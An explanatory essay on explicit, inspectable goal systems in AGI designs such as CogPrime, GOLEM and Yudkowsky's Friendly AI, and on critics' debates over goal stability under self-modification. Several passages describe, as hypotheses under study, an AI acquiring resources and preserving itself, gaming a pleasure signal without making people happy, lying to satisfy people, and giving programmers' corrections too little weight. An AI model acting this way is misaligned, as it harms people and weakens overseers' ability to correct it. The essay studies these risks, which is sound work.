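# Explicit, inspectable goal systems as a safeguard in AGI designs: CogPrime, GOLEM and their critics

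## The proposal and the argument for it

An explicit goal system is a part of an artificial intelligence that stores its aims as distinct, readable items of data, which its other processes look up when choosing what to do. Between about 2000 and 2013, a few people hoping to build machines with at least human-level intelligence argued that such a system would make them safer, because people could read the aims, correct them and guard them against tampering, which nobody can do with human motives. Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AI company Novamente, used the idea in two designs: CogPrime, a plan for a complete artificial mind, and the more theoretical GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture). Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described his own goal architecture in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

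Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, at about human level or above. Goertzel (2002) described the AI programs of the time as intelligent only in narrow domains and lacking autonomy, so that if someone used one for an immoral purpose, a human was to blame. He expected this to change with AGI.

Many attempts at AGI start from a cognitive architecture, a design that specifies a mind's lasting parts (memories, learning processes, goals, a way of selecting actions) and how they interact. CogPrime is a cognitive architecture that Goertzel set out in the two volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence*. The open-source software project OpenCog was meant to turn it into a working system.

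Goals need separate attention because competence does not bring good ones with it. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, differed about a great deal, but both worked with definitions of intelligence that leave the goal open. Goertzel's was "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and by that definition a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would count as very intelligent. (He added that the goal still struck him as stupid and out of harmony with the cosmos. Luke Muehlhauser answered that he did not know what that meant.)

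The debate also depends on the idea of self-modification, in which a system changes its own programs, including those that choose later changes. A self-modifying AGI could alter how it learns and, unless something prevents it, what it is trying to achieve.

### The Friendly AI thesis

Yudkowsky used "Friendliness", with a capital F, to mean that an advanced AI acts for human benefit. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), his short introduction, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

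Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explain why Friendliness might not come about by itself. An agent can reach almost any final goal more easily if it stays in existence, gains resources and becomes more intelligent, so an advanced AI would tend to seek all three. A superintelligent machine with the sole goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics, would have a use for the resources that people live on, even if it had no malice toward them. Once an AI matched its makers at designing AI, it could improve itself, and each improved version could make further improvements, perhaps too fast for people to correct a mistake in its goals.

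The argument so far supports taking care, but the Friendly AI thesis makes the stronger claim that an advanced AI will be dangerous unless someone has shown in advance that its goals are safe. The thesis was closely associated with the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) puts it most bluntly: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

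Most of that post is about what proofs cannot do. Cryptographers called Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme provably secure, but the proof assumed that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody had proved. It also left out an attack that Ron Rivest soon pointed out, in which the user is tricked into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. In 2007 a team published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page security proof. The proof contained an error, and another team broke the scheme two years later. MIRI expects the same two weaknesses in any proof about an AGI. The formal definition of friendliness may leave out something people care about, and the reasoning may be wrong.

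In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wanted proof of what an agent is trying to do, but did not claim to guarantee outcomes. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue cannot show that it will beat Kasparov, but it might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. An agent can recover from a failed tactic by revising its picture of the world and trying another. Self-modification leaves less room for error, because the AI may have to make a million code changes in a row without a single catastrophic one.

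If each change carries an independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of getting through *n* changes safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* is one in a million and *n* is a million, that chance is about 37 percent. Even a very good test leaves a small risk each time, and the risks accumulate, so *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post on the problem, rejects statistical testing for changes that could cause catastrophic failure. However, in a 2005 mailing-list message that MIRI quotes, Yudkowsky observed that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying axioms are consistent.

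Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* that MIRI's main concern was that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences.

### Better odds instead of a guarantee

Goertzel knew the thesis through his ties to the Singularity Institute. The institute and Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog in 2008, and for a while he held the title of the institute's Director of Research. Commenters on his blog later began telling him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was as good as killing everyone. He replied in October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, a post that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

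Goertzel wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for the thesis, and he put one together from four beliefs that he took its supporters to hold:

- A mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", a rapid and massive growth in intelligence through self-improvement, is fairly likely, and people could hardly stop it.
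- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very likely produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the others. In his view, human values had already changed many times and looked fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but expected gradual progress to the level at which one could begin. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to go well if it started from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

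In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and his Novamente colleague Joel Pitt explain why they gave up on the guarantee. A proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. If the proof depended on the physical environment, someone would have to formalize that too, without a complete and consistent theory of physics to work from. More generally, they find it implausible on its face that we could be strongly certain about the future behaviour of beings far more intelligent than ourselves. In his own post, Goertzel also suspected that any provably safe design would need infeasible amounts of computing power (he said the same of GOLEM), and that an AGI able to run on realistic hardware would always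 be unpredictable to some degree.

The objection from physics is weaker than it looks because it applies to a proof of good outcomes. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted a proof about the AGI's motivations, inside a computer chip that behaves almost perfectly deterministically. The objection from definition is stronger, and MIRI concedes that specifying friendliness seems much harder than specifying security because it involves "a heavy dose of philosophy". The two sides therefore disagree less about guarantees than it first appears. They disagree more about what to expect from an AGI that comes without a proof. MIRI expects certain failure, while Goertzel and Pitt think good design can influence the outcome.

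Their stated aim, a fairly ambitious one, is to make new AI systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". Yet they also write that the degree of bias anyone can achieve seems impossible to estimate quantitatively, so it's hard to see how they could know that the odds were better than even. The safer reading is that they hoped to improve the odds by some unknown amount.

Their nine proposals are to give AGIs the capacity for every kind of ethical knowledge people have; to teach them ethics through rich interaction suited to their stage of development; to build stable, hierarchical goal systems; to keep early self-improvement fairly slow, with extensive human involvement; to link AGI tightly with the "Global Brain" (people, computers and the internet treated as one information system); to foster deep exchanges between people with divergent views; to create a mutually supportive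 community of AGIs; to advance AGI software and AGI ethics together; and to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

### The proposal for a goal system

Goertzel and Pitt advise builders to depart from the human pattern only in their recommendation about goal systems. They argue that in people, "goal" is mostly a handy description. People adopt and drop goals, pursue several that conflict, go long stretches without any, and often pursue something other than what they think they are pursuing. An AGI could have goals in a stricter sense, with a goal store that its designers deliberately build.

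In this proposal, the designers create one or more top goals. The system uses its own intelligence to derive subgoals from these, possibly with guidance from teachers or programmers. Explicit pursuit of the goals then governs a significant percentage of what the system does.

Goal-directed activity can be "significant" without being all of a system's activity. OpenCog's design also includes what Goertzel and Pitt call spontaneous activity, partly because the route to a goal is often unclear and a system that could act only on known routes would get stuck. They expected this to alarm anyone who wanted a provably Friendly AI, and answered that the system could still check its spontaneous behaviour for predicted harm to the rest of its goal system. That check would cover harm to people only if the goals already did.

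They also want the top goals to be relatively stable, and suggest embedding each one in a network of related concepts instead of defining it as a bare number, such as an energy level that must stay above a threshold. The surrounding concepts might then keep steering the system in much the same way even if the goal itself disappeared. They leave open whether the top goals should be immutable. They would include among the top goals a better understanding of the other top goals and how those goals relate, so that a system with two conflicting goals would look for a balance instead of swinging wildly between them.

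OpenCog's goal system at the time was far more modest. Its characters in a virtual world had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty about their surroundings and seeking the company of other agents, all taken from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness. The experiments could teach them something about how goals interact, but did not test the safety proposal.

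Goertzel and Pitt argue against simply copying human motivation, mainly because human ethics relies on the human body. They trace empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to fall into rhythm with each other's breathing. A mind in a metal and plastic robot, or behind a text chat window, has neither. A human motivational system without a human body would therefore be artificial, and its behaviour could not be predicted from how humans have behaved. They make an exception for a complete digital human, body included, which psychologists could understand by analogy with ordinary people, but they thought building one was infeasible in the short or medium term.

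They concede a serious counter-argument. Society exists, so human brains evidently support at least moderately ethical behaviour, whereas nobody has a good understanding of the ethical tendencies of less brain-like systems. They reply that people are not consistently ethical and often abuse power when no one oversees them, so a machine with human-like motives and far more power than any human could be very dangerous. They add that nobody can easily predict how greater intelligence or a different body would affect a human-like motivational system. A person who could outwit the rest of humanity might discard ethics and follow personal wants.

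These are good reasons to distrust the human model, but they do not yet justify trusting a goal store. Predicting how greater intelligence would change a mind is also difficult for an AGI with explicit goals, unless those goals somehow make it easier. Goertzel and Pitt warn that such a system might not pursue the goals in its store, because other processes could push its behaviour the opposite way. They claim only that the design offers a better framework than close imitation of the brain. Supporting even that claim requires explaining what a goal store makes possible and why it would help.

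### Five premises and two conclusions

Goertzel and Pitt never set the argument out in steps. What follows is a reconstruction, and neither the list nor its wording is theirs, but an argument that runs from a goal store to friendly behaviour seems to need all five of these premises:

1. Designers can state the goals they want in the system's own representation.
2. The stated goals govern the system's behaviour.
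3. People can read the stated goals and protect them.
4. The stated goals survive self-modification.
5. The stated goals keep their meaning as the system's concepts change.

Goertzel himself doubted whether designers can state the goals. In his 2010 post he called human value nebulous, fuzzy and ever-shifting, and said that people grasp it mostly through empathy and experience and hardly at all through explicit statements. He concluded that an AGI would best learn human values by interacting with people. This view fits well with the proposals about ethical teaching but less well with a written top goal.

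Whether the stated goals govern behaviour depends on the rest of the architecture. A system can also have implicit goals, which are ends that its behaviour tends towards without their being explicitly stored. If habits and side effects of learning determine most of what the system does, even a faultless goal store might make little difference.

Goertzel and Pitt say less than one might expect about reading and protecting the goals. They note that open-source development lets outsiders find flaws in a design. They also note that a community of AGIs could correct its members more easily if each could inspect the others' minds, which favours explicit forms of knowledge. Neither point shows that a person can tell what the system will do by reading a top goal.

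The claim that an AGI's goals would survive self-modification has the best general argument behind it. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine someone offering Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not now want anyone to die, and most goal-directed systems should similarly decline to rewrite their own goals. Omohundro (2008) likewise expected almost all such systems to protect their utility functions (the measures by which they rank outcomes) from modification. But Yudkowsky and colleagues add that the AI must correctly foresee what its changes will do. If it misjudges them, the result can be goal drift, an unintended change in its goals over time. Goertzel and Pitt's remedy is to give the AGI a built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about its self-modifications.

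The premise about meaning is the least familiar. A goal is written in concepts, and a system that learns enough may replace those concepts with others, which is called ontology change. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's list of open research questions includes how an agent could keep desirable goals through such a change. Goertzel and Pitt want the system to deepen its understanding of its top goals, so their plan involves some change of meaning, and someone would have to distinguish the improvements from the losses.

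These premises might support two different conclusions. The stronger one is that the system will be friendly, which requires all five premises to hold for as long as the system runs. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59 percent. The premises are surely not independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly an argument weakens as it relies on more premises. Goertzel and Pitt explicitly disclaim the stronger conclusion.

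The weak conclusion is that a goal store makes friendliness more likely than it would be under a design without one. Premises that hold only partly or temporarily can still support this conclusion, because the store is useful if it helps people catch even one bad change to a goal that they would otherwise have missed. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post about the Singularity Institute's strategy, defends this kind of modest gain, arguing that researchers can work on stopgap safety measures and theoretical perfection in parallel. This won't persuade someone who accepts MIRI's maxim, which implies that any measure short of proof leaves the chance of success at zero.

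The weak conclusion also doesn't follow automatically for everyone else. A goal store that does govern behaviour makes a system follow whatever its designers wrote there more reliably, including their mistakes. If they wrote the wrong goal, a system that pursued it less reliably might have done less harm.

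## What makes a goal explicit, and what stands at the top

People can describe almost any machine as having a goal, so "explicit goal" is a useful term only if some machines fail to qualify. For comparing designs, a goal counts as explicit when it passes three tests:

- The system stores the goal as a distinct item.
- The processes that choose the system's actions read that item.
- Editing the item changes what the system does, in the way that the edit describes.

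The wording about the edit excludes accidental effects on behaviour. Deleting a random line from a program often changes what it does, usually by crashing it, but that doesn't make the line a goal. With an explicit goal, changing the stored text from "fetch the red block" to "fetch the blue block" should make the system go after the blue one.

The tests stay close to Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of a goal. He called it a piece of mental imagery that describes a state of the world, where the mind takes the actions it predicts will bring that state about. A reward signal, by contrast, is a number that a learning system receives after it acts and uses to adjust its habits. The number does not describe a state of the world, so reading it would not reveal what the system is trying to achieve.

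A rule links a condition to an action, as in "if the battery is low, drive to the charger". A robot that has only this rule will keep driving to a charger that someone has unplugged, whereas a robot that stores the goal of having a full battery could look for another socket.

A plan is a series of steps that the system expects to lead to a goal, so it depends on beliefs as well as on the goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Because the fault is in the belief, an inspector who read only the harmless goal would not predict the fire.

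An observer can infer a goal from a machine's behaviour even if the machine doesn't represent that goal. Yudkowsky imagines an adding machine that adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An observer will guess that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. The prediction may well be right even if 67 appears nowhere inside the machine, which might contain only a table of what to add to each number.

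### A thermostat, a chess program and a resolution

Yudkowsky's thermostat turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. It steers the room towards 73 but does not store that number anywhere, so the goal exists only in an observer's description. A thermostat with a dial stores the chosen temperature, its switch responds to that setting, and turning the dial changes what the device does. It passes all three tests, so an explicit goal does not require a mind. Yudkowsky reserves the term "goal-oriented cognition" for systems that have one image of the world as it is and another of the world as desired, and that choose actions by predicting their results.

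A chess program's evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, also passes. It is a distinct piece of code that the program uses to compare moves, and if someone set the value of a queen to zero, the program would start giving queens away. But the function doesn't specify the program's goal, which is to win. Deep Blue scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features because, as Yudkowsky points out, even a billion moves a second were too few to follow every position to a win or a loss. Pieces matter only because they help a player win, but someone who read the function without knowing chess might conclude that the aim was to collect them.

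A New Year resolution to exercise three times a week passes the storage test easily, especially if it is on the refrigerator door. Whether it plays any part in choosing actions on a wet evening in February is less certain. If someone crossed out "three" and wrote "five", most people's behaviour would hardly change. Yudkowsky thought that the human goal system had no single level at which one could find its top-level goals. They might be a person's stated philosophy, or the emotions, or pleasure and pain, depending on how one looked at it. (The phrase that came to his mind was "godawful mess".)

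### Drives and goals in CLARION

CLARION, a cognitive architecture for modelling human psychology, has explicit goals, but they are not at the top of the system. Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, distinguish them from drives, which include hunger, avoiding danger, belonging to a group and the wish for recognition. Many drives can be active at once, and the agent cannot easily inspect the process that generates them. A goal is more specific, and the agent pursues only one at a time.

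Each drive has a strength that the program calculates. For hunger the formula is

strength = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

where the deficit is how much the agent lacks food and the stimulus is how strongly food is present to its senses. With a deficit of 0.8 and no food in sight, the strength is about 0.23. If food is in plain view, with a stimulus of 1, it rises to 0.76.

A separate part of the architecture then sets the goal. It scores each candidate by multiplying each drive's strength by how well the goal has served that drive in the past, then adding up the results. Suppose hunger has a strength of 0.76 and the drive to avoid danger has a strength of 0.50. "Search for food" serves hunger perfectly and safety not at all, so it scores 0.76. "Eat under cover" serves hunger at 0.7 and safety at 0.6, so it scores about 0.83 and becomes the goal. (The figures for how well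 each goal serves each drive are invented.) The current goal gets a bonus, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth between goals. A simpler alternative considers only the strongest drive, and in this example the agent would search for food and ignore the danger.

The resulting goal passes the three tests. CLARION holds it as an item in a list or a stack, and its action-selection component takes the current state and the current goal as inputs. In one simulation, Wilson and colleagues used a change of goal to reproduce the way people sometimes answer a question from their own ignorance. For example, someone might reason that Henry Kissinger probably isn't six feet six, because they would have heard about it if he were. The system started with the goal of regular inference and replaced it with "lack-of-knowledge inference" when no conclusion became active enough. Under that goal,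 failing to find an answer led to a "no" if the system knew a good deal about the subject, and to no conclusion if it knew little.

But the drives keep setting the goal. If someone deleted "search for food" while hunger remained strong, hunger would probably soon restore it. Wilson and colleagues regard the implicit processes as primary and the explicit goals as a way to clarify and supplement them. An engineer who wanted to protect what CLARION pursues in the long run would therefore have to protect the drives.

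In CLARION, a goal is "implicit" if the agent can't access it by thinking, but a programmer can still open the file and change a value from 0.95 to 0.5. The implicit goals that matter for CogPrime are not stored anywhere, so there is nothing for a programmer to edit.

### The name on the node

Programmers choose the names of their data structures and can easily choose reassuring ones. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for such names. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the passage, which uses "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" as examples. A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether one could convince anybody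 that G0034 did some part of understanding.

McDermott was teasing his own profession. In a short appreciation of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes he ridiculed. Ireson-Paine describes wishful mnemonics as names for what one would like a program to do rather than what it does. Mitchell thinks the habit has continued since the programs of the 1970s. One of her examples is a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the goal of its Go program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players. She accepts that specialists may use such language as shorthand, but thinks it can still affect how they see their own systems.

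A structure that fails the three tests is not an explicit goal, even if it is labelled "GOAL". But a node labelled "friendliness" could pass them without being the goal of being friendly. If the node were renamed G0034, and nothing else depended on the name, the program would run exactly as before. The node's meaning to the system has to come from its connections: what the system perceives and remembers that bears on it, which situations the node scores highly, and which actions follow. To establish that the goal is friendliness, people would have to examine how the system applies it, including in situations that its builders had not thought of.

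Both Yudkowsky and Goertzel saw the problem. Yudkowsky warned that the box marked "Fulfill user requests" in one of his diagrams need not stand for "a suggestively named LISP token" (LISP was the usual programming language of AI research) and could be a complex of memories and abstracted experiences. Goertzel (2002) explained that he could not just write code to make his Novamente system feel pleasure when the people around it were happy, because it had no way to recognize human happiness. People are born with a lot of circuitry for that, such as the parts of the brain that specialize in faces. Both men concluded that a system would have to learn such concepts from people, but they disagreed about what should stand above those concepts in the goal system.

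### One goal and its consequences

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky makes Friendliness the only top-level goal, or "supergoal". Every other goal is a subgoal, which the AI values because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to more Friendliness.

The value passes backwards along the predictions. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing A is worth 8.94, so the mind chooses A, and the total desirability of A is the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83 percent chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's consequences then becomes less valuable and the value of doing A falls to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and the value of E automatically falls to 8.35. Yudkowsky wanted every subgoal to lose its value as soon as the reason for it disappeared, and he attached no importance to the decimal places.

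He called a system of this kind "cleanly causal" if one could regard it as containing only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. In such a system, a subgoal is just a belief that one thing leads to another. Friendliness therefore never has to override a competing goal, because a "goal" that does not lead to Friendliness has no value.

Self-improvement illustrates the difference. The programmers might want a young AI to spend most of its effort on becoming more intelligent rather than on helping the people nearby. They could make self-improvement a second supergoal with a larger weight, but Yudkowsky considered that a mistake. The programmers want self-improvement only because a more capable Friendly AI could help people more, and the AI should want it for the same reason. Otherwise it would keep improving itself even when that harmed people.

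The backward flow of value has exceptions, and a system that ignored them could do damage. C may usually lead to B, and B to A, even though C never leads to A. For instance, lying to people may usually satisfy them, and satisfied people may usually be better off, but people satisfied by a lie are not. Yudkowsky required the AI to notice such cases, so that B keeps its value but C inherits none. Safety therefore depends on how accurately the AI predicts, because a wrong prediction can make a harmful subgoal look Friendly.

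At first the AI will know too little to make many of these predictions, so the programmers supply them. They might type that curiosity leads to discoveries, and the AI treats the statement as evidence, like anything else it observes. Yudkowsky gave an example with numbers he admitted were made up. The AI begins with a 10 percent belief that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so 90 percent of the time if it is true, and only once in ten thousand times, by mistake, if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers make the statement in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false, so hearing it raises the AI's belief to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 percent.

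The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that programmers very rarely affirm something false. If they did so once in a hundred times, the result would be about 91 percent. Yudkowsky also noted what he called an unfortunate circularity, since the AI's trust in the programmers rests partly on what they have told it. He replied that the AI could test their reliability against the world, but conceded that an AI that already had reason to think their statements worthless might not respond to any amount of reassurance.

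The curiosity example is about a link between a subgoal and a goal, but he did not want the programmers' definition of Friendliness to be final either. The AI would start with a sketch, which he called "skeleton Friendliness", and fill it in from experience. It would also look for ambiguities and ask the programmers about them, again treating their answers as evidence. He wanted a real Friendly AI to be sensitive to what its programmers intended, and hoped that an ideal one would not follow a definition that no longer matched their intent. The AI could therefore later find that a programmer's statement of the supergoal was mistaken.

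This is an attractive answer to the worry that the designers will write down the wrong goal, but it makes the goal harder to inspect. The top of the hierarchy would contain the AI's current estimate of what its programmers meant. The AI also weighs the programmers' corrections instead of simply adopting them, so an AI that was already confident of a wrong answer might give them too little weight.

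### Goertzel's network of values

*Creating Friendly AI* quotes Goertzel praising the work as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". A year later he published his reasons for expecting the design to fail.

They came from his theory that minds are structured as a "dual network". In such a network, concepts form a hierarchy with the more abstract ones higher up, and the part of the mind that handles an abstract concept also tends to control the parts that handle its special cases. Other links cut across the hierarchy, so basic values draw some strength from the values derived from them. For example, an AGI might hold "value life" as a basic value, with "value human life" as one of several more specific rules beneath it.

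On this view, Yudkowsky's hierarchy is upside down, because it puts "Be good to humans", a rather specific value, above more general ones such as creating new ideas. Goertzel thought any radically nonhuman mind would also find this ordering unnatural. He expected self-modification to push the AGI's values into the dual-network form before long, and wrote that starting from a different form meant "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval". He thought such failures extremely probable and said Yudkowsky thought them fairly improbable. Goertzel acknowledged that no existing framework could settle who was right.

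Goertzel's argument conflates two ways of ordering goals, from ends to means and by how abstract they are. Yudkowsky's hierarchy uses the first. It places self-improvement below Friendliness because self-improvement is useful for Friendliness, regardless of how general either concept is. Similarly, a woman may study mathematics to support her daughter, and her values are not unstable just because mathematics is far more abstract than her daughter. Goertzel needs the additional claim that control in a mind follows abstraction, which is the dual-network hypothesis itself. He acknowledged that it was only a hypothesis, put together intuitively from several disciplines, though he thought it at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's case.

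He proposed instead to program the top of the network and teach the rest. He divided the values he wanted an AGI to have into Easy ones, which a program could measure mathematically, and Hard ones, which involve concepts the system would have to learn. The Easy values include creating new patterns, having a diverse set of patterns, preserving old patterns that have proved valuable, and keeping the system healthy. The Hard values concern life and happiness.

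Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of its PleasureNode, a component loosely modelled on the signals that make people feel pleasure. The designers wired this node to respond to the patterns. For the Hard values, Goertzel intended to let human teachers directly raise the system's pleasure, which they would do repeatedly when it was in the presence of living things and happy people. He considered waiting until the system had its own concept of human happiness and then connecting that concept to the node. But Novamente spread each concept over many nodes and links, so the right ones would be hard to find, and connecting them might change the concept. He also thought the system was relatively likely to undo such tinkering later.

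One of his reasons for wiring in values came from practice. The Novamente team had found that its early prototypes needed a built-in goal of staying healthy, because a system that uses up all its memory stops working, and a primitive one cannot be relied on to deduce that this would ultimately be bad for other living beings. This is a reason not to rely on a young AI to derive everything from Friendliness unaided. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's full design, in which the programmers could affirm that running out of memory is harmful, though the system would still need to be able to act on the affirmation.

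Goertzel partly acknowledged a weakness in the proposal. He guessed that the Easy values were more likely to survive repeated self-modification, and gave the Hard ones "at least a prayer of survival". But the Hard values make the system care about people. A superintelligence that kept only its love of new and varied patterns would count as a success for goal stability, yet it might well be very dangerous.

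The teaching method also gives up much of what an explicit goal offers. The PleasureNode passes the three tests, since the system stores it, acts to satisfy it, and would behave differently if someone rewired it. Human happiness does not pass them at first, because the system has learned to associate it with pleasure, and an inspector who looked at the node would find no mention of it. A system whose goal is to satisfy the node also has a reason to look for ways of doing so that don't require people to be happy.

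### Waser's objection

Yudkowsky later proposed a different top-level goal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), which would have a machine carry out what people would want if their goals were, in some sense, perfected. Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes the position as holding that the only way to reduce the risk to humanity sufficiently is to give machines an "explicit and inalterable top-level goal" of fulfilling CEV. He objects that people are too diverse for anyone ever to find a coherent set of ordered goals that do not conflict. But he argues that because functioning societies exist, there must be common ground on which everyone can live together, and he would build on that.

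Waser blames the danger on treating intelligence as mere problem-solving. He would extend the definition to include the desire to live and work in an inclusive community and improve life for all. He claims that an AGI intelligent in this sense would be a companion to people and pose no existential risk.

His point about diversity is a fair challenge to anyone who has to write the top goal. The redefinition achieves much less. A machine that solves problems superbly but has no wish to live with anyone would fail to be "intelligent" in Waser's sense and would be exactly as dangerous as before. This is close to the mistake McDermott mocked, except that the wishful name is now attached to the whole system. Waser also argues that ethical behaviour is an attractor for goal-driven systems, meaning a pattern they tend to settle into. He supports this by observing that people are basically moral and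 lapse through lack of foresight. But humans, as he says himself, are descended from a long line of animals that survived by living in groups, and an AGI would not be.

### What they disagreed about

Yudkowsky had built an entire design around an explicit goal, and in 2002 Goertzel doubted that such a goal would last. Goertzel's later quarrel with the Singularity Institute can give the opposite impression, that he was offering explicit goals to people who wanted proofs instead. Even in 2002, though, he wanted some values programmed in, and advised against any architecture that made this impossible unless there was no alternative. Waser urged researchers to determine and codify the goals they meant an AGI to have.

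Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Waser disagreed about what belonged at the top level and how far anyone could rely on it. Yudkowsky put human benefit there and wanted every other aim to follow from it. He insisted on a clean structure because people tend to rationalize a messy one, and he ruled out safeguards that would work only while the AI was limited in intelligence or believed something false. Goertzel put abstract values at the top because he thought they would last. He said his approach had a better chance but "no guarantee", and he wanted experiments with AGIs of less than human intelligence before anyone made definite claims. Waser gave a stronger assurance than either of them but supported it less well.

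Goertzel's view of the top level changed. In 2012, he and Pitt recommended a goal system in which designers choose the top goals and subgoals are derived from them. That system is much closer to Yudkowsky's hierarchy than to the network Goertzel had defended ten years earlier.

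## How CogPrime stores goals and acts on them

In *CogPrime*, a long overview of the design, Goertzel (2012) distinguishes CogPrime, the plan for a mind, from OpenCog, the software for building it. He separates them because OpenCog can also run quite different systems, and someone could in principle build CogPrime with other tools. In 2012 most of the design existed only on paper. People had used some of the finished parts separately, for instance to generate biological hypotheses from the abstracts of research papers.

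Three of CogPrime's components matter most for its goals. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is a reasoning program that draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain facts. MOSES evolves small programs by varying and combining the candidates that do best. ECAN allocates the system's attention using an artificial currency. All three work on a shared memory called the Atomspace.

### The Atomspace

The Atomspace is a network of nodes and links, both of which Goertzel calls "Atoms". A link can join more than two nodes. It can also point to another link, which lets the system store a statement about a statement. One of his examples records that Ben Goertzel is incompetent in the context of golf.

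Each Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it. The attention value estimates how useful the Atom is likely to be, both now (short-term importance) and in the long run (long-term importance). For example, the system might remain confident that cats eat mice while the short-term importance of that belief rises and falls with the conversation.

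A person could read some of this network. The belief that cats eat mice, for example, consists of a link that applies "eat" to "cat" and "mouse". But Goertzel warns that most Atoms have no English label, and most concept nodes will look to a person like groupings of links to other groupings of links.

The system also stores most concepts in two forms, a compact "key" and a "map", which is a much larger pattern of weak associations spread across the network. If a robot has played with blocks, its key for the concept of a tower contains the towers it knows best and the main facts about them. Activating the key usually activates the map. If the system forgot the key, it could probably rebuild it from the map with some effort, though the rebuilt key might differ slightly.

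If an accident damaged a goal's readable key, the rest of the network might repair it, much as Goertzel and Pitt hoped when they proposed surrounding each goal with related concepts. But if someone deliberately rewrote the key to correct a badly chosen goal, the network might later restore something close to the old version.

### From a top-level goal to an action

Goertzel chose to represent CogPrime's goals as declarative knowledge, in the same network as the system's beliefs. The goal store is the set of Atoms that the system treats as goals. Goertzel calls the top-level goals "ubergoals" and describes them as pre-programmed. For a robot in a laboratory modelled on a preschool, the ubergoals might be to please the teacher, gain knowledge and skills, and keep its own body from harm.

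A goal leads to action through statements that Goertzel calls cognitive schematics, which have the form

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

where ∧ means "and". If the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it can expect to achieve the goal, with a certainty given by the statement's truth value. A virtual dog might learn that when there is a stick nearby and its owner says "fetch" (the context), bringing the stick back (the procedure) pleases the owner (the goal).

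Much of the system's learning consists of filling in the missing parts of such statements. Given the goal and the context, MOSES can search for a procedure that works. Given the goal of getting food and the procedure of begging, PLN can look for a suitable context, which will probably involve a friendly person. Even when all the parts are known, the dog has to estimate how reliable the statement is. It can recall what happened when it asked Bob for food before. If it has only asked Bob for toys, it can reason that the two requests are similar. If Jim has a lot in common with Bob, asking Jim might work too.

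Subgoals come from the same kind of reasoning. A dog that wants food may notice that other dogs are often on their way to food, and adopt the subgoal of following them. This is reasonable, but the subgoal is only as good as the belief behind it. If the other dogs are chasing a ball, following them may not lead to food.

The system can't reason about everything at once, because the number of possible chains of inference grows too quickly. ECAN limits the work by treating short-term importance as a currency. A goal can pass some of this currency to its subgoals through what Goertzel calls requests for service, and it then spreads to related Atoms and to the processes that might help. The Atoms with the most short-term importance make up the system's "attentional focus", where most of the thinking happens.

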